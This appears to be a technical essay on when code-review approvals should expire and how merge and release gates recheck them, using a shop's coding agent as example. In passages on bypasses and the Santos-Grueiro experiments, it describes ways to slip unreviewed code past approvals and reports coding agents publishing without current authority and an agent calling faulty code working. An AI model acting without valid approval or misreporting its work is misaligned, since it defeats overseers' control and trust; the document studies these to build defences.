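Bitbucket Server, a code host for companies, used patch IDs to decide whether to withdraw approvals. In Bitbucket's *Option to Unapprove On Any New Commit, Regardless of the RescopeAnalyzer's Analysis*, a user complained that a developer could push whitespace changes without losing approvals. From version 4.2.1, administrators could switch off the patch-ID comparison, but only for the whole server.

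### How platforms keep or drop an approval

GitHub, GitLab and Gerrit each use a different test for whether a change is still the one that was approved. GitHub dismisses stale approvals only if a team turns that setting on. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, it then records the diff at the time of approval and dismisses the approval if the diff later changes.

The merge base is the closest common ancestor of the branch and the main line. For the login limit, it is M1. Since June 2023, an approval has also lapsed when the merge base changes after the review, although GitHub promises in *security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) to preserve approvals in most cases where the new merge base introduces no changes.

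After the colleague merges her work into the main line, the merge base (the closest common ancestor) of B and M2 is still M1. It becomes M2 only when someone rebases the agent's branch or merges M2 into it. The rule therefore leaves the approval of B in place when the clock changes.

A rebase gives every commit a new hash, so GitLab used to treat rebased commits as new code and remove approvals even when the diff hadn't changed. After a complaint about this, GitLab's programmers looked for a way to detect whether anyone had made "a meaningful, programmatic change" to the diff, and they chose the patch ID, according to GitLab's *Use `patch-id` to identify diffs*. In its paid tiers, GitLab now removes approvals by default when that ID changes. A team can also keep all approvals, or remove only those of the people responsible for the files that changed. GitLab's *Merge request approval settings*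 doesn't specify how the comparison handles whitespace, so a team that writes Python should try an indentation change on a test project first.

Gerrit treats a reviewer's opinion and a test result differently when a change is updated. Each uploaded version of a change is a patch set, and people and programs vote on it under labels. Each label has a copy condition that determines which votes carry over to the next patch set. Gerrit's *Review Labels* gives the defaults. A Code-Review vote carries over after a clean rebase if the diff, including the surrounding lines, and the commit message are unchanged. A Verified vote, which usually comes from a CI program, carries over only if the new patch set also has the same parent files. Applying the same diff to the same parent files produces the same source tree, so Gerrit in effect ties the test result to the tree.

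| Event after approval | GitHub, with dismissal switched on | GitLab, default | Gerrit, Code-Review | Gerrit, Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the commit message | stays | stays | lapses | stays |
| Someone rebases cleanly onto M2 | lapses | usually stays | stays | lapses |
| The main line moves to M2 and the branch stays put | stays | stays | stays | stays |
| Someone changes only the indentation | lapses, since the diff has changed | depends on how GitLab runs patch-id | lapses | lapses |

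In the third row, every approval and test vote stays in place after the change from seconds to milliseconds, because these rules react to changes on the branch and the branch has not changed. Platforms cover this case in other ways, such as requiring a branch to include the latest main line before its tests count. According to GitHub's *Protected Branches Improvements*, that requirement catches incompatible changes that cause no merge conflict.

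The defaults matter because all three platforms let teams loosen the rules. One Gerrit condition copies votes whenever the list of changed files stays the same, so an agent could raise the limit in limit.py from five guesses to five thousand and keep the approval. Another condition keeps votes on a merge commit when only the target branch has moved. This saves CI runs, but if the agent's change were a merge commit, its old test result would still count despite the new clock.

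As a milder alternative to dismissal, GitHub can require someone other than the last person to push to approve the most recent push. Earlier approvals stay valid, so on a pull request that needs five reviewers, only one has to look again. But if a contributor adds unapproved code after the reviews, it can be merged with just one person's approval, and GitHub recommends dismissal to teams that worry about this.

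In June 2023, GitHub made two other changes that closed gaps a commit hash alone wouldn't have closed. Previously, someone could create the merge commit locally, add unreviewed edits and push it, and GitHub would accept it if it had the right parents. In the shop, such a commit would have had B and M2 as parents but could have contained any files. If either dismissal or the most-recent-push rule is on, GitHub now compares the commit's contents with its own merge and rejects the commit if they differ. GitHub also used to combine approvals from separate pull requests that pointed to the same commit and target branch. An approval now counts only for the pull request on which the reviewer gave it.

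GitHub handles objections the other way round. If two open pull requests have the same head commit and a reviewer has rejected one of them, nobody can merge the other until someone approves it or dismisses the objection. Gerrit's strongest negative vote likewise blocks every later patch set until the reviewer changes it. This makes sense for a gate that should fail closed, because the agent could otherwise remove an objection by pushing a new commit.

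Dismissing a review by hand is another way around an objection. When the reviewer isn't available, GitHub by default lets anyone with write permission dismiss a review that blocks a merge, and a coding agent's account may well have that permission. Teams can restrict dismissal to named people, teams or apps. Since July 2026, they have also been able to do this through rulesets, GitHub's newer way of protecting branches, according to *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026).

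### When users can't see why an approval lapsed

Approvals that lapse for no visible reason annoy people, and some respond by removing the protection. Gearset sells deployment software to teams that use GitHub. Bazarova's *why are my reviews being dismissed in my pipeline* explains to Gearset's customers why merging one pull request can invalidate the approvals of all the others, although their contents haven't changed. This can happen when the branches share commits, because the merge base moves when one of them merges the shared commits into the main line. In the GitHub discussion thread *Can not merge pull requests after approval due to The merge-base changed*, one user got past the merge-base message by switching off dismissal. Another pushed the same commit under a new branch name, then got it approved and merged.

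Patch IDs can also confuse users, because the ID depends partly on the lines around an edit, so merging the main line into a branch sometimes changes it. GitLab's *Do not reset merge request approvals when doing a rebase* describes a customer who did this routinely and found that approvals disappeared after some merges but not others. This was the intended behaviour. A later proposal, GitLab's *Expose `patch-id` in the UI to make approval reset more understandable*, would at least let users see the ID. A gate can prevent most of this confusion by reporting which identifier changed, its old and new values, and which event changed it.

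A rebase can also obscure who wrote the code. GitLab can bar anyone who added commits to a merge request from approving it. If someone else rebases the branch, Git records that person as the committer, and the original programmer may be able to approve her own work. A team that relies on this rule needs to know who pushed each version as well as what the commits contain.

### Range-diff and signed authorizations

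Graphite's *dismiss-stale-approvals* (2024) is a GitHub add-on from a company that sells code-review tools. It runs range-diff on the old and new versions of a branch and dismisses approvals only if the diff has changed. This would spare the shop a second approval after a clean rebase. But the add-on relies on range-diff's output, which Git's developers reserve the right to change. Range-diff also skips merge commits by default, so an agent could merge M2 into its branch and add an extra edit to the merge commit, and the comparison wouldn't show it. The --remerge-diff option would show the edit, because it includes whatever a merge commit contains beyond what Git would have produced.

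None of these comparisons helps if the server that hosts the code is hostile. Git can verify a signed commit, but it doesn't sign the pointer that makes one commit the tip of the main line. As *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026) explains, a server could move that pointer back to an older, properly signed commit, and a programmer who fetched it would see nothing wrong. In the shop, this could restore M1, which has no login limit. Gittuf adds a log to the repository that records every movement of a branch as a signed entry chained to the one before.

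An authorization in gittuf is a signed statement that a named branch may move from one recorded state to another. It gives the new state as the merged tree, which the approver can compute beforehand. An authorization to merge B into M1 therefore doesn't permit merging B into M2. The change of clock would invalidate this authorization, but not the ordinary approvals in the table.

### Choosing an identifier for each claim

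A reviewer's judgement of a diff applies to its exact text, including whitespace. If she found the login limit readable and faithful to the plan, a clean rebase doesn't change what she read. But her belief that the limit works also depends on code outside the diff, such as now(). The review record should therefore identify the base as well, unless the change is only a spelling correction, for which the diff text is enough. When the main line moves, a program can list the files that have changed since the review and ask her to look again if the new code imports any of them. This would catch a change to the clock, which limit.py uses directly, but miss a change two or three imports away.

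A test result belongs to the source tree on which the tests ran. Identifying that version by its tree rather than its commit hash avoids rerunning the tests when someone edits a commit message or squashes commits. If the main line hasn't moved since the agent updated its branch, the merged tree is identical to the one CI tested, and the gate can accept the existing result. Once a new commit reaches the main line, the trees differ and the tests have to run again. The record also needs the library versions, unless a lock file fixes them, and the commit hash if any tests read the Git history, for example to work out a version number.

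Permission to merge is best tied to the merged tree and the name of the target branch, as in gittuf. Permission to release is best tied to the image digest, the only one of the five that covers the libraries. This is awkward if the shop rebuilds the image between approval and release, since a stored timestamp is enough to change the digest. The shop can build once and send the same image from staging to production, or make its builds reproducible, so that the same inputs always give the same bytes.

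The digest does not cover feature flag settings. If the shop puts the login limit behind a flag, the approval should include the flag's value. Releasing the image with the limit off and turning the limit on the following Monday are separate actions, and the second affects customers without changing the program.

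## Why an approval should expire when the change does

Once a gate can detect a changed version, the team has to decide whether the old version's approval still counts. Practice is divided. In Phabricator, a code-review system, an accepted change stays accepted by default when its author updates it. The *Differential User Guide* defends this default on the grounds that it encourages authors to make minor fixes after acceptance. The argument for the opposite rule, that a new version needs a new approval, has four premises.

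1. An approval rests on what the approver examined.
2. A new version may differ from that in ways that matter.
3. Nobody can rely on the author, human or agent, to say whether it does.
4. Asking again costs less than the harm to be expected from not asking.

If all four hold, the old approval doesn't authorize the new version.

### Do the premises hold?

In *human race between Code-Review+2 and new patchset*, Martí describes reading the second version of a colleague's change in Gerrit while the colleague uploaded a third. He pressed "Send" without reloading the page, and Gerrit recorded his approval on the second version. The change then showed no approval, which confused him because his project's settings would normally have carried the vote forward. But the record accurately reflected what he had examined, since he hadn't seen the third version.

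A busy approver may approve a change without opening the diff because she trusts its author, and the next commit doesn't weaken that trust. The first premise doesn't accurately describe her approval, but it still works as a rule about responsibility, because she can fairly answer only for a version that existed when she decided.

A new version may differ from the approved one in ways that matter, even if it is an improvement. Commit B repairs the login counter, but it also makes every login depend on a new database table. If that table fails, customers might be unable to log in, and nobody who approved A had considered that risk.

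A team can't rely on the author alone to decide whether a new version needs another review. She knows the version best, but she wants the change merged and may be honestly wrong. The shop's agent confidently described its faulty first counter as working, and it would have described a second mistake the same way. Authors can also be wrong about the review status of their own work. A Phabricator user, kparal, complained to the developers that an updated change still appeared in green on the author's page, so the author might push it without realizing that nobody had reviewed the latest update.

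Whether asking again is worth the cost depends on the change. Let $c$ be the cost of a second look, including any delay, $p$ the probability that the update brings in a harmful fault, $d$ the chance that the second look catches it, and $L$ the loss if nobody does. Asking again pays when

$$c < p \, d \, L.$$

Suppose a second look takes $20 of the owner's time and catches half of all harmful faults, and a break-in through the login page would cost the shop $50,000. Asking her to look again is then worthwhile if more than one update in 1,250 introduces a fault that would allow a break-in. For a spelling correction on the help page, where the worst mistake might cost $50, it is worthwhile only if more than 80% of updates do harm. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for the login limit and false for the spelling correction.

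Delay can cost more than the approver's time. Chromium's *Minimizing Review Lag Across Time Zones* describes how, after a terse comment, 48 hours can pass before an author in another time zone can ask what the reviewer wants, and another 24 before the answer arrives. If each day without a login limit costs the shop $500 in stolen accounts, a one-day wait raises the break-even point to about one harmful update in 48.

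### The approval as a receipt

The gate needs an approval that a program can compare with the current state of the change. Pang and colleagues store each approval as a receipt with seven fields:

$$r = \langle \text{actor}, \text{action}, \text{target}, \text{version}, \text{scope}, \text{issuedAt}, \text{consumed} \rangle.$$

The last field records whether someone has already used the receipt. For a consequential transition in state $G$, with $H(G)$ as the current head, the validity rule is

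$$\begin{aligned}
\text{valid}(r,G) \Leftrightarrow\ & \text{trusted}(r.\text{actor}) \wedge r.\text{target} = \text{target}(G) \wedge r.\text{version} = H(G) \\
& \wedge \text{allowed}(r.\text{action}, r.\text{scope}) \wedge \neg r.\text{consumed} \wedge \text{fresh}(r,G).
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the shop's owner decides at 10 a.m. to merge commit A despite the reviewer's finding, because a limit of fifteen guesses a minute is better than none, but nobody merges it. That afternoon the agent answers the reviewer's comment with commit B, and at 2:30 a colleague sees the word "approved" on the page and presses the merge button.

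| Term | What the program checks | Result for the attempted merge of B |
|---|---|---|
| trusted | The actor is on the list of people who may approve | true: the owner is on it |
| target | The receipt names this work item and this environment | true: the login limit, main line |
| version | The receipt names the current head | **false: the receipt names A, the head is B** |
| allowed | The action falls within the declared scope | true: a merge, without deployment |
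| not consumed | Nobody has used the receipt | true |
| fresh | The receipt hasn't expired, and no special ground for cancelling it applies | true: the owner set no earlier limit than midnight |

The gate blocks the merge because one term is false, even though B is better than A and the owner would probably have agreed to it. When it blocks a merge, the gate should identify the two commits, show the diff between them and send the owner a new request. The receipt for A stays in the records as a true account of what she decided in the morning.

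The rule also stops the colleague from using the receipt to merge A, since the head is now B. Anyone who can push to the branch, including the agent, can disable a valid approval this way. That would be a problem during an attack, when the owner wanted A live at once. The shop could stop the agent from pushing to the branch between an approval and the merge.

Two terms need care when a team implements the formula. Pang and colleagues explain that "allowed" tests the requested action, but the formula compares the receipt's action with the receipt's own scope. A receipt for a merge would pass that comparison even if someone was trying to deploy. The version term covers only the head. If the main line moves from M1 to M2, with its new clock, the head remains B and a receipt for B still matches. MewDesign's release worker separately checks whether the target branch has moved and stops if it has.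 A team that relies on the formula alone should build that condition into "fresh".

*Beyond Object Validation* (2026), a proposal for releases of several linked documents or programs, adds the type of decision and the approver's role to the required fields. Approval of one artifact or risk doesn't count for another unless an explicit policy permits it. A security specialist's approval of the login limit would therefore not cover whether the support desk can cope with locked-out customers.

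### One day at MewDesign

Pang and colleagues audited the records that their automated workers had left on GitHub over just over two days in July 2026. They found 50 records across 26 issues and pull requests: 17 about phases and leases, 14 plans, 7 review ledgers, 7 handovers of test evidence, and 5 version locks, each of which ties a proposed test release to one exact commit. Three of the five pull requests with a lock reached the test environment, where their running software was checked. The other two stopped before the merge, so a lock didn't commit anyone to a release.

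One of the three releases shows both an approval that the workflow refused and one that lapsed.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:17 | The planning worker stores version 1 of the plan |
| 05:59 | A reply contains the approval phrase and some additional text; the program doesn't accept it |
| 08:03 | A reply with the exact phrase arrives, and the building worker may start |
| 11:40 | The reviewing worker stores its review |
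| 12:42 | The release worker locks the commit |
| 13:52 | A separate approval of that exact commit arrives |
| 14:16 | The workers have verified the build and the software running in the test environment |
| 14:59 | A further review leads to a new head; the old lock, approval and test evidence lapse |
| 15:01 | A replacement route to the test environment is ready |
| 15:56 | The reviewing worker finds that the trial merge and the CI results still refer to an earlier state of the target branch, and stops |

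The refusal at 05:59 was strict because extra words in a reply may be a condition rather than a thank-you. A program that searched only for the word "approved" would miss the condition in "approved if the migration is reversible". The refusal added a wait of two hours and four minutes until the exact reply arrived. In all, the change spent nearly four of the nine hours before 14:16 waiting for the two approvals.

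In the afternoon, the approval no longer applied because the version had changed, so the workflow didn't have to judge whether the new head was close enough to the old one. An hour later, the reviewing worker declined to reuse passing test results because they belonged to a different relationship between the branch and its target. A person took charge of the later merge, so Pang and colleagues don't count it as an automated recovery.

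The case shows that the rule can run in a commercial product and that it stopped a change once. It can't show how often the rule would fail, because there was only one such episode, nobody deliberately tried to get a stale approval past it, and the study has no comparison group. Whether the new head contained a fault is unknown, so the stop may have prevented harm or only caused delay. All four authors work for MewDesign, the system's main designer extracted and analysed the records himself, and the raw records are private.

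### Has anyone exploited an old approval?

There seems to be no well-documented public case of harm from unreviewed code merged under an old approval, but staged tests show that it can happen. In one, described in a bug report to Wikimedia, a tester had a harmless commit accepted in Phabricator and then uploaded a harmful revision of it. The revision stayed accepted, and the commit message in the local copy named its supposed reviewer. Google closed a similar loophole in its Chrome and ChromeOS projects after a security firm reported it, and found no sign that anyone had exploited it, according to SecurityWeek.

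Attackers planted an access token in the account of a former contributor to Plone, an open-source content management system, and waited two months. On 7 January 2026 they used it for force pushes, which replace a branch's existing commits instead of adding to them. People first spotted the malicious code in three open pull requests, before it was merged (Plone, 2026). Neither Plone's advisory nor *Security incident on plone GitHub org with force pushes*, a later account by Plone's release manager (van Rees, 2026), mentions whether anyone had already approved those pull requests. The only malicious code that reached a main branch was force-pushed there directly, so it needed no approval, and it was never included in a release.

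The Plone attack supports the premise about authors, because the person who pushed wasn't the person named on the push. But it doesn't show that expiring approvals would have prevented anything. Plone responded by blocking force pushes to its main and maintenance branches.

The Open Source Security Foundation nevertheless recommends withdrawing approvals when new commits arrive. Its *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* describes an attacker who adds dangerous code just before the merge, but rates the lack of such a rule as low severity. The lack of known cases could mean that $p$ is small, or it could mean that such merges are hard to notice afterwards, since the page shows an approval and a merge, as it does for every other change. Pang and colleagues mention that code at MewDesign once changed after approval and that they then tied approvals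 to versions, but they don't report what happened to the changed code.

### When the reviewer asked for the change

A maintainer reads a colleague's change and approves it with a small comment about a confusing name. When the colleague fixes the name, the approval expires, and he can't merge until she approves the change again. She had approved it knowing that the code would be fine whether or not he took her advice. To her, the rule protects nobody and delays him for taking the advice, since he could have merged at once if he had ignored it.

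This objection is right about what she decided. She approved the version in front of her and any version that followed her advice. To speed up reviews, Google tells its reviewers to approve in certain situations while their comments are still open. Chromium advises against a second round of review for trivial changes. An approval can legitimately cover several versions if the approver means it to, but a program has to recognize which versions those are, and that is difficult.

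*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) solves this for edits that the approver spells out. In its design, one program holds the credential for merging or publishing and acts only on a valid approval record. An approver may approve, reject or supply an exact edit. The program applies a supplied edit to the old version and stores hashes of the old version, the edit and the result. The approval covers the result, and any later change to the result voids the record. If the shop's reviewer writes "rename `n` to `failures`" as an exact edit, nobody has to ask her to approve the renamed version. Chromium's advice to suggest a specific name instead of just objecting to the current one fits this design well.

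A program can't check whether a new version satisfies a vaguer comment, such as "please find a clearer name". The maintainer can still rely on her colleague, whose judgement she knows from years of work. But an agent asked for the same fix might also tidy the surrounding function or adjust a test, and the version that replaces it next month may behave differently. For small changes by trusted people, it is reasonable to let an approval stay valid after the fix. For an agent's change to the login code, the owner should look again, though not necessarily at everything.

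### Reading only what changed since last time

Repeated requests lower $d$, an effect the inequality doesn't show. An owner who has to approve the same pull request five times in a day will probably read the fifth version less carefully than the first. If her chance of catching a fault falls from 50% to 5%, the break-even point for the login limit rises from one harmful update in 1,250 to one in 125. A strict rule can therefore weaken the reviews that justified it. The doubling of approvals without comments that He and colleagues found is consistent with this, although their study didn't examine repeat requests separately.

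One remedy is to shorten each request. Google's *Critique* describes the company's review tool, which can show the diff between any two uploaded versions of a change. After approving A, the owner would read only the edits between A and B, which are the new table and the code that uses it. Her new approval would still name B as a whole.

This works only if the tool shows everything that changed. On Van Rees's machine, the malicious commit at Plone looked like a whitespace change because the code came after a long run of spaces and ran past the right edge of his terminal. Short diffs can also mislead because five updates may each look harmless but together undo a property the owner relied on at the start. For risky changes, she should occasionally reread the full diff.

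A team can also ask fewer people to approve again after an update. One add-on for Gerrit keeps an approval unless the update changes files that belong to the approver's group. It ignores changes that come purely from a rebase, but treats a conflict resolution as a new edit because somebody had to write it. In the shop, the database specialist would have to approve again for commit B, but the person who checked the wording of the error message wouldn't.

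### Letting evidence lapse only when something it depends on changes

Approvals and test results sometimes disappear even though nothing relevant changed. TVL's *OMG*, a bug report from a group of programmers who use Gerrit, reports that editing a commit message removed the passing test vote. The vote couldn't be restored because the new version had no build to rerun.

Koch deals with this by having each evidence record declare what it depends on. The possible dependencies are source code, requirements, policy, environment, tools, models, datasets, hardware and authority. After a change, an assessment marks each dependency as unchanged, in need of revalidation, stale or unknown. The gate may reuse a record only if all of its dependencies are unchanged and the list of dependencies is complete:

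$$\text{reuse}(e) \Rightarrow \text{complete}(\text{dep}(e)) \wedge \forall x \in \text{dep}(e):\ x \text{ is unchanged}.$$

For the login limit, sensible declarations would lead to these results.

| What changes | Owner's acceptance of the plan | Review by a model | CI result | Staging probe's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pushes a new commit | stays | lapses | lapses | lapses |
| The shop moves its staging environment to a new database server | stays | stays | stays | lapses |
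| The shop switches to a newer reviewing model | stays | lapses | stays | stays |
| The owner lowers the limit from five failures to three | lapses | lapses | lapses | lapses |

The rule can fail if dependencies are declared carelessly. If the review of commit B lists only limit.py as a source dependency, the change from seconds to milliseconds in clock.py won't invalidate the review, and the gate will reuse it even though it no longer holds. Koch therefore adds that unknown or partial coverage doesn't count as evidence that nothing changed. For riskier work, the team has to recheck more when coverage is incomplete. Few teams could list every file a login depends on, so the shop would often end up repeating most of the checks. The rule saves the most where dependencies are simple, as on the help page, and the least where repeating the checks takes the most work. Koch plans to measure how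 precisely such a rule identifies what needs checking but has no results yet.

Bindschaedler and colleagues report figures for a stricter form of reuse, which applies a past decision to a new case. The governance policy must be the same version, the new case must match the old one exactly after some normalization, and the earlier approver's authority must still be valid. For pull requests, the match covers the repository, the policy version, the test and static analysis results, and the diff. The program then writes a new record that points to the original decision, so the old approval never directly authorizes the new action.

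In a replay of 33,056 traces of agent pull requests from AIDev, this rule would have spared 0.9% of reviews. Adding a rule that let documentation-only changes through raised this to 8.5%, and the outcome differed from the recorded human decision in about 1% of the spared reviews. With a comparable rule for short, low-risk passages in machine-translated articles, the outcome differed from the recorded decision in roughly 63% of the additional passages let through.

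The 0.9% is a poor estimate of how many repeat approvals are pointless. The collection has about one trace for each pull request, so the figure mostly reflects how often one pull request resembles an earlier one, rather than how often a second push to the same pull request leaves everything relevant unchanged. The full rule also requires proof of authority, which the public data didn't contain. Still, the figures are some evidence that a team won't save much by reusing exact decisions, and that a plausible shortcut needs testing before people rely on it.

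The objections are therefore partly right. Expiry isn't worth the trouble for changes that can do little harm, and it's a burden on a small team whose members know each other's work and live many time zones apart. Such a team can let an approval stand when only listed types of file change, and still have it expire after any change to logins, payments or the gate's own rules.

### Other ways for an approval to run out

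An approval can also become unsafe while the code stays the same. The simplest safeguard is a time limit, which protects against changes in circumstances that nobody recorded. The shop's owner might approve the release of B until Friday at five, because the support desk is closed at weekends. By Monday the code is unchanged, but a new kind of attack may have appeared, or she may have left the company. A shorter limit lets fewer stale approvals through but forces more needless repeats, and no published trial shows how long it should be. Where possible, it is better to record the reason itself, such as "only while the support desk is open".

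Published designs differ on what should happen when a policy changes during a release. Suppose the shop decides, while the release of B is under way, that every change to the login code needs two approvers. Bindschaedler and colleagues fix the policy version when the transaction starts and judge the whole transaction by it, so one approval would still be enough for B. Koch compares the policy again immediately before the action, which would stop the release. Fixing the version makes decisions easier to reconstruct later. But teams often tighten a policy because something has just gone wrong, and then they would want the new rule to apply to releases already in progress.

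At MewDesign, permission to release a commit to the test environment never extends to releasing it to production. Conditions within an environment can also change after someone approves a release. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that compares the changes an agent makes with those that someone approved. A different target, value, revision, starting state or execution context voids the approval. If the recorded state includes the value of the shop's feature flag, switching the flag also voids the approval.

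Limiting each approval to one use covers a case that all of these conditions miss. Suppose the shop releases B, finds that pranksters are locking customers out, and rolls back an hour later. A scheduled agent then detects that production isn't running the approved image and releases B again. The approver is still trusted, and the version, target and policy all match, so only the consumed field can stop the second release. In EffectMatch, each approval also permits only one execution, so a retry or a competing worker can't reuse it.

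Legitimate retries then need separate treatment. If the network fails halfway through the first release, the shop can't tell whether the server received the request, and it can't try again if the approval counts as used. Bindschaedler and colleagues attach to each request a key computed from the approval record. The key identifies repeated requests, as the keys in Zhao and colleagues' gateway do.

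## Checking the version again at merge and release

An approval can be valid when a program checks it but out of date a second later, when the program acts on it. Programmers call this a "time of check to time of use" fault. Suppose the shop's owner has approved merging commit B, and a release program is about to merge it.

| Time | Event | Head |
|---|---|---|
| 14:30:00.0 | The program reads the approval and the head; both name B | B |
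| 14:30:00.4 | The agent pushes commit C, a tidier version of the counter that nobody has read | C |
| 14:30:00.9 | The program asks GitHub to merge the pull request | C |
| 14:30:01.2 | GitHub merges C | C |

The program applied the receipt's validity rule correctly, but unapproved code still reached the main line. A faster program would shorten the gap between the check and the merge but wouldn't eliminate it. If the approval had been stored on GitHub and the shop had turned on dismissal of stale approvals, GitHub would have refused the merge. A gate that stores its receipts elsewhere needs its own protection against changes made after the check.

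Even someone who has thought about this mistake can easily make it. Bazel, a build tool, uses a bot to examine pull requests to its public module registry and merge some of them. Bazel's *bcr-pr-reviewer* describes how the bot fetched the pull request's latest commit a second time and stopped if it had changed since the analysis. It then called GitHub's merge function without naming a commit, so a push between that check and the merge would have been merged unexamined.

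### A merge that names its commit

Bazel's fix adds the optional `sha` field to the call to GitHub's merge function. The field contains the hash that the head must have. GitHub now compares the hashes itself when it handles the merge, and if the head is different, it refuses the merge and returns error 409. In the timeline, the program would have sent B's hash at 14:30:00.9 and got an error.

GitHub (2026) now recommends a newer function that queues the merge and runs it in the background. If the caller leaves out the hash, this function records the head at the time of the request and cancels the merge if anyone pushes afterwards. That wouldn't have helped the shop, because C arrived before the request. The program should therefore always send the hash in the approval, not one it has just read from the pull request.

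Error 409 also differs in the newer function, where it means that someone has already requested a merge of this pull request, perhaps with other options. The response contains the earlier request's identifier. A program written for the old function could mistake this error for a changed head. If the program waits for the earlier request to finish, it may be following a merge of a different commit. It can check which commit is being merged by reading the expected hash, which GitHub includes while the request is waiting. GitHub deletes the result 24 hours after its last update, so the gate has to copy it into its own records.

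Other platforms have had the same gap. In GitLab's *SHA parameter in accept merge request API*, a customer asked for an equivalent of GitHub's field. The problem also arises before a merge. Red Hat's *Mitigate the Time-of-Check to Time-of-Use (TOCTOU) race condition vulnerability* describes a case where an administrator comments on a pull request to allow CI to run on it. GitHub's notification of the comment omits the commit hash, so the CI program has to fetch it separately, and a new commit can arrive in the meantime. Red Hat added an option that requires the administrator to include the hash in the comment.

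### What else to recheck

Things other than the head can also change. Koch wants the program that carries out a merge or deployment to recheck six items in one indivisible step just before it acts. The examples come from the shop.

| Koch's item | Condition for merging B | A change that it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Subject digest | The head is still B | The agent pushes C |
| Policy digest | The gate's rules are the ones under which it judged the evidence | The shop now requires two approvers for login code |
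| Authority and revocation | The owner may still approve and hasn't withdrawn | She withdrew the approval at 14:29 |
| Single-use approval | Nobody has used the receipt | A second worker has already merged B |
| Action and scope | The request is a merge into the main line | The request also starts a deployment |
| Dispatch guard | The main line is still at M2 | A colleague has just merged something else |

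A dispatch guard is a condition attached to the permission to act. Koch takes the idea from *Cognitive Admission Control* (2026), a design for actions with serious consequences. According to the summary of that design in *Before Agents Act* (2026), a successful check produces a single-use certificate containing a digest of the proposed action, the state versions that must still hold and an expiry time.

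GitHub's `sha` field covers the first row. For the last row, Git can move a branch on condition that it still points to a given commit, and it can combine several such conditions in one transaction. If the shop ran its own Git server and stored the owner's approval under a separate pointer, these instructions to `git update-ref --stdin` would check the approval and the main branch together.

```
start
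verify refs/approvals/login-limit <approval record>
update refs/heads/main <merged result> <M2>
prepare
commit
```

If the owner has withdrawn the approval by moving or deleting its pointer, or if the main line has left M2, Git changes nothing.

### When the approval changes and the code doesn't

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) develops a general version of this idea, called commit-time authorization. "Commit" here means the moment an action takes lasting effect, as in a database. At that moment, at least one complete and current justification must cover the exact action. A justification combines an approval still in force, the facts it relied on, any steps that had to finish first, a match between the request and what the approver allowed, and permission to use this route.

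All the parts must belong to the same justification. Suppose the owner's approval of A is valid until midnight, and she approved B at two o'clock but withdrew that approval at 2:25. A careless gate might ask two separate questions. Is there a live approval? Yes, the one for A. Does an approval name the current head? Yes, the one for B. The gate would merge B, which no live approval covers. Santos-Grueiro calls this evidence pooling. With $J$ for a justification and $s$ for a required part, the safe rule and the faulty one differ in the order of the quantifiers:

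$$\exists J\ \forall s:\ \text{current}(J, s) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall s\ \exists J:\ \text{current}(J, s).$$

The second formula lets each part come from a different approval. The receipt rule prevents this pooling because it tests one receipt at a time. Pooling has so far appeared only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, but a gate assembled from several services could easily check each part separately.

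Approvals that didn't match the executed action are better documented. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval didn't cover. For example, a user approved a Claude Code plugin at a fixed commit, but the program fetched the tip of a branch with the same name as the commit. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the content of a script the user had allowed to run. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern one product, OpenClaw, so they can't show how common the fault is.

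An experiment with coding agents followed two bug fixes from the first edit to publication. The agents ran on OpenHands, an open-source agent platform, and a separate service held the permissions to publish. After an agent had read its approval for production, the service silently revoked it. Three models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5) each went through this four times with a gate that checked only the repository's state. All twelve changes passed their tests and went into production. When the gate also checked the approval in the same Git transaction, no changes went into production.

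The first gate never checked the approval and the second always did, so neither result is surprising, and the agents' behaviour is more informative. None of them queried the approval's status before first trying to publish. After the refusal, they published to staging in eleven of the twelve runs under a separate approval that the instructions had named as the fallback. Two smaller models mostly failed before they reached publication.

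In a second study, with simulated services, Santos-Grueiro tested whether notifying the agent would be enough. Sonnet completed its task without authority in 30 of 36 runs when it wasn't notified of the change and in none when it was. For GPT, the number of such runs fell from 25 to one. Notices are clearly worth sending, but they can't replace the final check because the owner may withdraw her approval after the agent's last check.

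Strict version checks cause problems when many workers write to the same place at once. Santos-Grueiro had sixteen workers simultaneously send updates to one record, each tied to the record's current version. One update succeeded and advanced the version, so the service rejected the other fifteen. Likewise, if sixteen pull requests each required the main line to be at M2, only one could merge.

### Merge queues

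A merge queue puts pull requests in order and tests each one together with everything ahead of it, as GitHub's *Managing a merge queue* describes. If a spelling correction for the help page is first in the shop's queue and the login limit is second, the queue tests the login limit together with the spelling correction.

1. GitHub creates a temporary branch with M2 and the spelling correction, and asks CI to test it.
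2. When the login limit joins, GitHub creates a second temporary branch with M2, the spelling correction and B. CI can test it while the first test is still running.
3. If both pass, GitHub merges the second temporary branch into the main line, which then contains both changes.
4. If the spelling correction fails, GitHub removes it from the queue, rebuilds the second branch from M2 and B alone, and has it tested again.

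CI now tests the code as it will be on the main line after the merge, including the colleague's clock in milliseconds. Its tests may still miss that semantic merge conflict, so the shop could make the staging probe, which sends one guess a second, a required check in the queue. If the probe failed, GitHub would remove the login-limit change from the queue before the fault reached anyone else. The queue would still miss the mobile login gap because no test tries that login yet.

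The temporary branch has a different hash from the pull request, so a program that looks up test results under B won't find those for the merged code. Because the approval is tied to B and the test record to the merged tree, the gate has to store which tree came from which head. GitHub also lets a team merge a group of pull requests in which some have failed their tests, as long as the last one passes. This prevents an unreliable test from holding everyone up, but it can leave a commit in the main line's history whose own test failed, and the shop shouldn't build a release from that commit.

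On 23 April 2026, a fault in GitHub's merge queue produced incorrect merges when a queue group held more than one pull request and the team used squash merges. Later merges undid changes that earlier ones had made. GitHub (2026) counted 658 affected repositories and 2,092 affected pull requests, and GitHub's *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026) gives the period as 16:05 to 20:43 UTC. If the fault had removed the login limit from the main line, the limit's pull request page would still have shown a successful merge. A gate can detect this by checking that the source tree of the new main-line commit has the same hash as the tree that CI tested.

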